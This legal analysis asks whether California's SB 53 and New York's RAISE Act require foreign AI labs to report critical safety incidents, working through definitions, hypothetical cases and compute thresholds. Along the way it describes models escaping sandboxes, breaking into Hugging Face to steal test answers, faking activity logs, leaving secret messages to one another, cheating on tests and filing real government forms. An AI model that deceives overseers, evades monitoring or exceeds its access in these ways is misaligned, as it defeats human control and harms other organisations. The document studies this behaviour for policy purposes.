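# Reporting AI safety incidents abroad: do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reach foreign labs?

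## What the two laws require and the cases to be tested

California and New York each require developers of the most compute-intensive AI models to report certain serious events to a state office. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The events, called "critical safety incidents", include some thefts of a model, some losses of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

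California and New York also have an interest in accidents involving large models trained outside the United States. Suppose a lab abroad loses control of a model that it never offered in either state. Must it report the accident to either one, and could the state find out if it didn't? The statutory text settles part of this. Most of the rest depends on interpretation, because SB 53 has applied only since 1 January 2026, the RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and courts have tested almost none of the territorial questions.

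Both statutes concern the "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the "frontier developer", a person or non-governmental organisation that has trained such a model or begun to. A model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs (a question, an image, code) into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's monitoring, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model.

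Governments want incident reports because AI companies hold information that officials need. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench bad policy if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law requires them to share some of the evidence. In the findings at the head of the statute, reproduced in an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators said that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, and that public authorities needed to learn of emerging risks promptly.

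*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release issued by the Governor of California on 18 November, reports dozens of recent cases in which a model broke out of its developer's test environment and exploited security flaws in other organisations' systems.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The case for reports of events abroad is less direct, but those events can also lead to harm at home. Stolen model weights can easily be copied to another country, and a model that deceived its developers in one country may go on sale in another a month later.

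### The duty to report

In California the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. In New York it goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department calls this office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Both statutes place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the amended RAISE Act, in the text posted by the New York State Senate, puts the incident duty on "a frontier developer", without the word "large". Press accounts sometimes wrongly give the $500 million figure as the threshold for the whole law, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) does.

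Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident, and the two definitions match almost word for word:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable danger of more than fifty casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage, materialises and causes harm.
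3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Both states require the same four items in an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A foreign lab could provide all four without revealing in which country the incident occurred, or whether anybody in California or New York can use the model. DIGIT could require that information, since the RAISE Act allows it to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's reporting section, as codified and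 reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives Cal OES a narrower power to issue regulations that designate federal reporting standards as an acceptable substitute.

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written while the bill was pending, described the period as 15 days "of the incident", but the enacted text counts from discovery, which gives a developer that learns late more time. New York allows 72 hours from either a determination that an incident has occurred or the developer's learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has.

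In a hypothetical case, a lab's security staff find logs at noon on 1 March 2027 that would persuade any reasonable person that an intruder has copied a model's weights and used them to injure someone. An inquiry confirms this on 9 March. New York's deadline falls at noon on 4 March, before the inquiry ends. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so California's deadline could be 16 March, if the word means seeing the evidence, or 24 March, if it means confirming the incident. New York's text is also ambiguous, because it joins its two triggers with "or" without adding "whichever comes first". But if a slow inquiry could restart the clock, the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect, so the earlier date is the safer reading.

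When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours and change the recipient. The developer must notify "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Neither statute names Cal OES or DIGIT for these reports. For an emergency in Seoul or Paris, the appropriate authority may well be the local police, in which case a foreign lab could meet the 24-hour duty without notifying any American official.

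The state office would then depend on the ordinary report, and the better reading of both statutes is that the lab still owes one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to the New York office within 72 hours. Both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a lawyer could take to mean that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. But the office could then miss the gravest incidents and leave them out of its annual summaries. The same reasoning applies to California's 15-day deadline.

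A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report. Both offices must review developers' reports. They must also accept reports from the public, but may choose whether to review those.

Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws: California's Public Records Act and Article 6 of New York's Public Officers Law. The same exemptions cover a separate set of documents that only large frontier developers must send, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer may specify in California but DIGIT must agree to in New York.

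Both laws allow officials to share confidential incident reports with other government bodies. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list does not include foreign governments. In New York, DIGIT may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, a phrase with no stated geographical limit, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Reports that DIGIT shares remain exempt from disclosure.

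The public gets an annual summary in anonymised and aggregated form. California must produce one from 1 January 2027 and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. New York must produce one from 1 January 2028, and DIGIT may also use its summary to recommend changes to the law. Neither office may include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers will probably not be able to tell whether any foreign lab has ever reported, unless an office chooses to break its totals down by country.

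Federal reporting could eventually replace part of this procedure. Either office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer may then declare that it will comply by following the federal standard. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it files the federal one. SB 53 has no such clause, so Cal OES might have to rely on the federal government to forward reports.

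### How the laws reached their present form

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required incident reports within 72 hours, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Legislators left all three requirements out of SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

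New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and announced amendments she had already agreed with legislative leaders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original article of the General Business Law with a new one that uses California's definitions but keeps New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. Anything written about the RAISE Act before that date, including the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states, describes a statute with different thresholds and much higher penalties.

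As of early December 2026, only California's duty is in force, and a developer that discovers an incident this month does not have to report it to New York under the RAISE Act. New York is still hiring staff to run its system. The first full-time hire at its new AI oversight office was reported on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened a portal on 10 November, but it is for registration, which large frontier developers must complete by 1 January 2027. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, with hiring under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

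Both laws may soon change again. In September 2026 Newsom convened experts to recommend updates. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as background a series of apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, are not law. They include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

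StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would include independent audits, more authority for regulators to scrutinise how companies develop models, and possibly limits on computing resources. Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

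### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases test the laws' territorial reach. In each, the lab qualifies as a frontier developer, its headquarters, staff and training computers are outside the United States, and one of the four kinds of reportable event happens abroad. The cases differ in whether the lab does business in California and New York and whether people there can access the model.

1. *The model on sale.* The lab sells a model to customers in both states, and the incident abroad involves that same model. For instance, a thief copies its weights from a server in the lab's home country and uses them to hurt someone there.
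2. *The model held back.* The lab sells one model in both states, but the incident involves another that it never offered in either. This might be a more capable successor that so far only the lab's own researchers use.
3. *The free download.* The lab has no office, customers or contracts in either state, but it has posted a model's weights online, where anyone in Sacramento or Albany can download and run them. The incident involves that model.
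4. *The model kept at home.* The lab does no business in either state and keeps the model inside the company, or sells it only in its home market.

The cases have to vary the lab's business ties to the state separately from the model's availability there, because the legal tests depend on different things. The reporting duty falls on a developer and covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whichever those are. Under New York's scope clause, coverage depends on the model's connection with the state. A court's power to hear a case against the lab (personal jurisdiction) depends on the lab's contacts with the state. If a lab sells one model in a state and withholds another, the state may have jurisdiction over the lab but no connection to the model that failed. With the free download, the model may be running on thousands of machines in the state even though the company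 that trained it has never operated there.

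## Which events must be reported

The four test cases assume that a reportable event has already happened at the foreign lab. In practice, few incidents would qualify. If nobody is physically hurt, a developer may not have to tell California or New York that a thief copied its most capable model, or that a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers.

### Theft of weights

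Stealing model weights, or reading or altering them without authorization, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The injury can be slight, since both legislatures reserved the phrase "serious injury" for their definition of catastrophic risk.

If a contractor at a lab in Seoul stole the weights of an unreleased model and sold them to a criminal gang, the lab would not have to report the theft to California or New York, even if the contractor confessed. The same would be true of a lab headquartered in San Francisco.

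In September the gang uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, equipment fails, and a patient dies. Because the March theft has now resulted in a death, it is a critical safety incident, and the reporting deadline runs from when the lab discovers this. But the lab can't monitor a copy running on the gang's machines. Its staff may read about the hospital in the news without connecting the attack to their model, and then neither state's deadline starts.

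Lawyers could also dispute whether the theft caused the death, since the gang chose to attack the hospital. But neither statute requires the theft to be the direct cause, and the ordinary meaning of "results in" seems broad enough to include harm inflicted by the thief's customer. Reporting the theft also does not have to mean accepting blame, since the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm.

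This category hardly applies to the free download, because weights that the lab has published for anyone to copy cannot be stolen.

### Loss of control

Losing control of a frontier model is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither statute defines "loss of control". In ordinary usage, the phrase suggests that a model is acting against the wishes of the people running it and they can't promptly stop it.

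Suppose a lab in Paris has a model operating the machinery in a robotics workshop. If the model ignores a command to stop and a robot arm breaks a technician's wrist, the incident is reportable. It would not be reportable if the model had instead wrecked €40 million worth of equipment without injuring anyone.

Legislators also left open whose control matters. Elsewhere in the definitions they referred to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", but in this category they named nobody. This could determine whether the category covers freely downloadable models, because a lab doesn't control the copies that other people run. If only the developer's control counts, the category excludes a copy in Albany that injures someone after ignoring its user. Counting the user's control too seems the better reading, since the text doesn't limit the category to the developer's control,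 but the developer would still have to learn of the injury before it owed a report.

### Catastrophic harm

Both statutes also cover "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material danger that a developer's work with a frontier model will help to cause one of two outcomes in a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do at least one of the following:

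- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both states exclude dangers that come from information anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, or from the model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

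If a Tokyo lab's unsupervised agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) attacks a payment network and destroys $1.2 billion of property, the lab has a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. If engineers contain the damage at $900 million, it is less clear whether the lab must report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, treats the thresholds as a measure of actual harm, so the smaller loss would fall short. The wording could also mean that the thresholds describe the size of the risk, and that any harm counts once such a risk starts to materialise. No court has chosen between these readings, but the first is more natural, because a risk of losing a billion dollars hasn't really materialised when the loss is smaller.

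"Property" includes intangible property, but the theft of weights worth several billion dollars wouldn't qualify by itself if a human stole them, because the model would have done none of the three listed things. A model that copied its own weights out of the lab would come closer, since it would be evading its developer's control, but the lab would still have the original and somebody would have to put a price on the loss. A fall in the lab's share price wouldn't count toward the billion-dollar threshold. New York excludes lost equity value in a separate section, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, lists the same exclusion for California.

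### Deception of the developer

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, so it is the most likely source of a report about a model that has never left a foreign lab. The developer must report an event in this category only if it meets all four conditions.

Suppose a lab in Singapore uses an unreleased model to write software for its own researchers. Staff discover that for three weeks the model has been giving itself access to machines outside its assignment and editing the activity logs to hide it.

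The model used deceptive techniques against its developer, which meets the first condition. Deceiving only a customer or another company wouldn't count. The deception must also aim to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, as falsifying the logs does. Finally, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and here the model was doing ordinary work.

The last condition is that the deception takes place "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which depends on what the model was hiding. If it concealed that it had skipped some software tests to finish sooner, the deception shows that the model is untrustworthy but has little connection to an event with fifty casualties. Concealing attempts to enter a power company's network is much more closely connected to a catastrophic cyberattack. Neither statute sets a baseline for measuring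 the increase or explains how large an increase is material, so a lab that would rather not report will often have a respectable argument for staying silent.

### The place of the event

None of the four categories mentions a place. The definition refers to models, weights, developers, people and property, and neither legislature added "in this state" to any of these terms. Injuries to fifty-one people count the same whether they happen in Osaka or Oakland. Events at the labs in Seoul, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore would also be classified the same way if those labs moved to California.

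The closest thing to a geographical term is the exclusion for lawful activity of "the federal government". This presumably means the US government, so a foreign lab couldn't use it to exclude dangers arising from its own government's lawful activity. New York's scope clause concerns the model's connection with the state, not where the incident happens. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and whether a court should imply one is a question about the reach of the whole statute, not about the definition.

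Several incidents in 2026 involved harm abroad from a Californian developer's agents. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters tied OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It also describes how, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

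Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the German incident. Neither Mission Local nor LawAI mentions any injuries in the German, Australian or RubyGems incidents, and without an injury or a billion dollars in damage, an incident can qualify only under the deception category. The website's location doesn't explain why the German incident wasn't covered. The definition doesn't exempt injuries in Australia, so if the breach there had delayed someone's treatment and injured them, it could have qualified as a loss of control.

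In the test cases, the lab is abroad instead. The definition does not depend on the lab's location either. If a Korean lab's agent breaks into a clinic's computers and injures a patient, the event qualifies whether the clinic is in Busan or Sacramento, although California would have a much stronger claim to be told about an event in Sacramento.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most thorough argument about how the definition applies concerns a breach in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

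OpenAI had been testing internally how well the models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from the open internet. The models escaped. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

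California legislators held a hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. The background paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

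Snow's statement comes from the office that receives the reports, so developers will take it seriously. It doesn't bind a court or the attorney general, who enforces the statute and has announced an investigation of the hack. Mission Local's account of the hearing doesn't make clear which part of the definition Snow thought was missing.

Arnold and Llerena had analyzed the definition in July. Three of the categories require actual harm that did not occur, so only the deception category could apply. They found each of that category's conditions uncertain.

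On deceptive techniques, they pointed out that the models had got round the restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But the models may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public reports didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

Evidence published after Arnold and Llerena's analysis and Snow's statement strengthens the case that the incident met the first two conditions. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, whose scope OpenAI had restricted. According to Mission Local, the METR report found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a clear example of deceiving a developer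 to defeat its monitoring.

Sources disagree about whether the evaluation exception covers OpenAI's test. KQED reported that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because it covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed or even contemplated an attack on a real company.

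The exception is better read narrowly, as covering only behaviour that the evaluation was designed to elicit. One could argue for a broader reading because the statute uses the loose word "context", and because a developer who removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack should expect it to attack whatever confines it. But that reading would make the phrase "designed to elicit this behavior" nearly useless, since a developer could exempt almost any misconduct by pointing to whatever test was running at the time. The difference matters a good deal for models that a lab holds back or keeps at home. A lab may spend months testing a model that it never releases, and a broad exception would remove much of that period from the duty to report.

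The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial harm and injured nobody, and they thought it fell far short of the mass casualties or property damage that the statutes address.

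The opposite view is also reasonable. Two of the causes listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, closely match this incident. Hundreds of agents did both at once and hid some of their activity. Competent lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether this made fifty casualties materially more likely.

The reporting duty might also not have applied if the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach had not passed the computing threshold for a frontier model. LawAI notes that public data does not establish whether it had.

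Some escapes involve no deception, so the deception category does not cover them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, reviewed its own tests. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper, it found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode, in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Neither account describes a model trying to deceive Anthropic, so the question of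 catastrophic risk would not arise.

The committee's background paper and KQED's summary both describe the reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both leave out deception, which must also be reported. A foreign lab that relied on either would wrongly conclude that it had to report only incidents that caused such harm.

### How legislators narrowed the definition

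California's legislature first considered a wider definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft that covered any theft of weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. According to the September analysis, legislators later narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

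| Event | California draft, July 2025 | Both statutes today | SB 53's whistleblower provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or tampering with them | Always | If death or bodily injury results | If death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property results |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury | If it causes death or bodily injury |
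| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | As in the draft, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as both statutes today |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |

Under the July draft, the lab in Seoul would have reported the theft in March, within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI would have struggled to avoid a report about Hugging Face, because the deception category had no risk condition and the loss-of-control category included financial damage. The draft also applied to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models, not only those above the computing threshold. Since legislators deliberately removed these provisions, a court is unlikely to interpret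 the law as if it still included them.

The last column comes from California's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose certain dangers, and it defines those incidents slightly differently for that purpose. A theft of weights that causes only financial loss counts under that definition, although the developer needn't report it to Cal OES. The difference may be a drafting oversight. Either way, it shows that legislators knew how to include property damage, which makes it harder to argue that the reporting duty covers it too.

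New York's original bill, passed in June 2025, required reports of any "safety incident". The term included the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, even if nobody was injured. It also included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage.

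So the bill did cover theft without injury, provided the theft was evidence of increased risk. The theft from the lab in Seoul would probably have qualified, since a capable model in the hands of a criminal gang is itself such evidence. For the Hugging Face breach, the only question would have been whether it showed increased risk, not whether the models had deceived OpenAI or what the test was designed to elicit. The amendment of March 2026 repealed this text before it took effect.

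State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

### Proposals for a wider definition

Arnold and Llerena make two arguments for a lower threshold. First, if developers report only deaths and enormous losses, officials will mostly receive news they already have. Second, it is often impossible to tell whether an event amounts to deception or shows increased risk without the kind of information a report is supposed to supply. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. Because the existing laws require so little in each report, they think it is reasonable to cover a wide range of events, and that legislators should save the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

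*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that rogue agents had breached, government evaluators and developers that chose to disclose them. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps, because several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

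LawAI has drafted specific amendments to SB 53. Developers would have to report each of these events when it occurs, whether or not anyone suffers harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased weights, or their alteration or copying;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or its disruption.

Frontier developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if it fell within one of the catastrophic-risk scenarios or arose from automated AI research. Cal OES could add further categories by regulation. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. It would also cover near misses that the developer considers important to public safety, public health or national security.

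Much of this would restore what legislators removed in 2025. LawAI's method differs mainly in preferring events that a developer can observe, such as somebody copying the weights. LawAI doubts that a developer can judge with confidence whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Because reporting only what they observe gives developers a reason not to look, LawAI would also require them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

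OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the cost could protect established companies from smaller competitors. This objection is stronger against continuous monitoring than against a wider definition, because filing a four-item report costs little, although a developer has to detect an incident before it can report one.

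Newsom signed his executive order on AI safety on 18 September. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, he was responding to alarm over rogue AI incidents. LawAI reports that the order called for an updated definition of critical safety incidents that would include losses of control like the one at OpenAI. The Governor of California's November announcement of the resulting recommendations includes the phrase "expand safety incident reporting", but doesn't specify which events would count or whether a developer would have to report an incident that hurt nobody.

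A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. This is a fair account of the present statute and a sensible limit on any future one, since Cal OES doesn't need a report whenever an employee clicks on a fraudulent link. LawAI's list is consistent with that limit. It covers incidents involving the model weights themselves, attacks that a model carries out, escapes from a developer's controls and damage to critical infrastructure, but not ordinary break-ins.

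A better objection is that one of those categories, circumventing a developer's controls, could produce a huge number of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and some of that cheating might count. A lab running thousands of agents could generate reportable events every hour, and a small state office would struggle to pick out the serious ones. For events that don't need an urgent response, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and combine. That would suit minor circumvention but not the theft of a model, since officials can do much more about a theft in the first week than at the end of the quarter.

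Even LawAI's version would apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law, that this scope is too narrow. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, small enough to run on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

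## Which foreign developers meet the statutory thresholds

Many well-known labs outside the United States may not be frontier developers, although the four test cases assume that the foreign lab is one. A lab that has never trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations does not have to report incidents to either state, however serious they are.

### What counts toward the threshold

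An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, counts both integer and floating-point operations, and New York uses the same wording. The total includes the original training run, in which a language model learns to predict text by processing an enormous collection of it, and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. It doesn't include running the finished model for customers.

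Some training methods are hard to fit into this definition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then using them as teachers for one final model. The final model's compute total clearly includes its own training, but it is less clear whether the teachers' training counts too. A developer just below the threshold would have good reason to leave that out.

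The definition of a frontier developer also covers planned computing, so a lab that intends to use 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts the training run. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a lawyer could argue that an unfinished model doesn't qualify yet and that the lab needn't report an incident involving it. The better reading is that the lab must report the incident, because both statutes refer to a person who has "initiated the training of, a frontier model", which implies that a model can be a frontier model before its training is finished.

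Suppose a company in Berlin downloads a free model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and uses another 2 × 10^25 to modify it. The result seems to be a frontier model, since the statutes add the computing power used for later modifications to that of the original training run. However, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and neither the Berlin company nor the original developer did. Read literally, the statutes leave the model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to report its incidents. A court could close this gap by crediting the Berlin company with the original run, but then any student who slightly adjusted a much larger free model would also be a frontier developer.

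### Estimates for foreign models

Outsiders usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six. They use six because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, roughly two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out how to adjust the model. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation for these models includes only the active parameters.

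DeepSeek's largest V4 model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is about a tenth of the threshold. Mistakenly using the model's total of 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 and put DeepSeek well over the threshold. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but these would have to use more than nine times as much computing as the original run for the total to reach the threshold.

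Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is harder to classify. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. At that size, the original training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used. The table's entry for K3 is based on the assumption that Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did. The table also includes K3's predecessor, from the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), and a small Japanese model from the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

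| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B (Japan, 2026) | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2 (China, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China, 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (China, 2026) | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |

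If the assumption about K3 is roughly right, Moonshot increased its training compute about sevenfold in a year. Another increase of that size would take the next Kimi model past the threshold.

An estimate can also start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing trends, uses this method to estimate how much computing power Chinese labs use. It generally assumes Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and utilisation between 15% and 35%. Under those assumptions, reaching 10^26 operations takes between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours.

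The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project. The model's developers budgeted about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Reaching the threshold in that time would have required each chip to sustain 3.2 × 10^16 operations per second, more than thirty times the H800's peak. The B200 is faster than the H800, but not nearly that fast, so A.X K2's original run must be far below the threshold.

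The Chinese delivery company Meituan may have had enough computing power to train its LongCat-2.0 model past the threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* reports that Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips matched the H800 and ran at 35% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 67 days. The model's size makes it less likely that Meituan
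 exceeded the threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and used as much training data as DeepSeek's V4. With that much data, Meituan would have exceeded the threshold only if about 500 billion parameters were active for each token, ten times as many as in V4.

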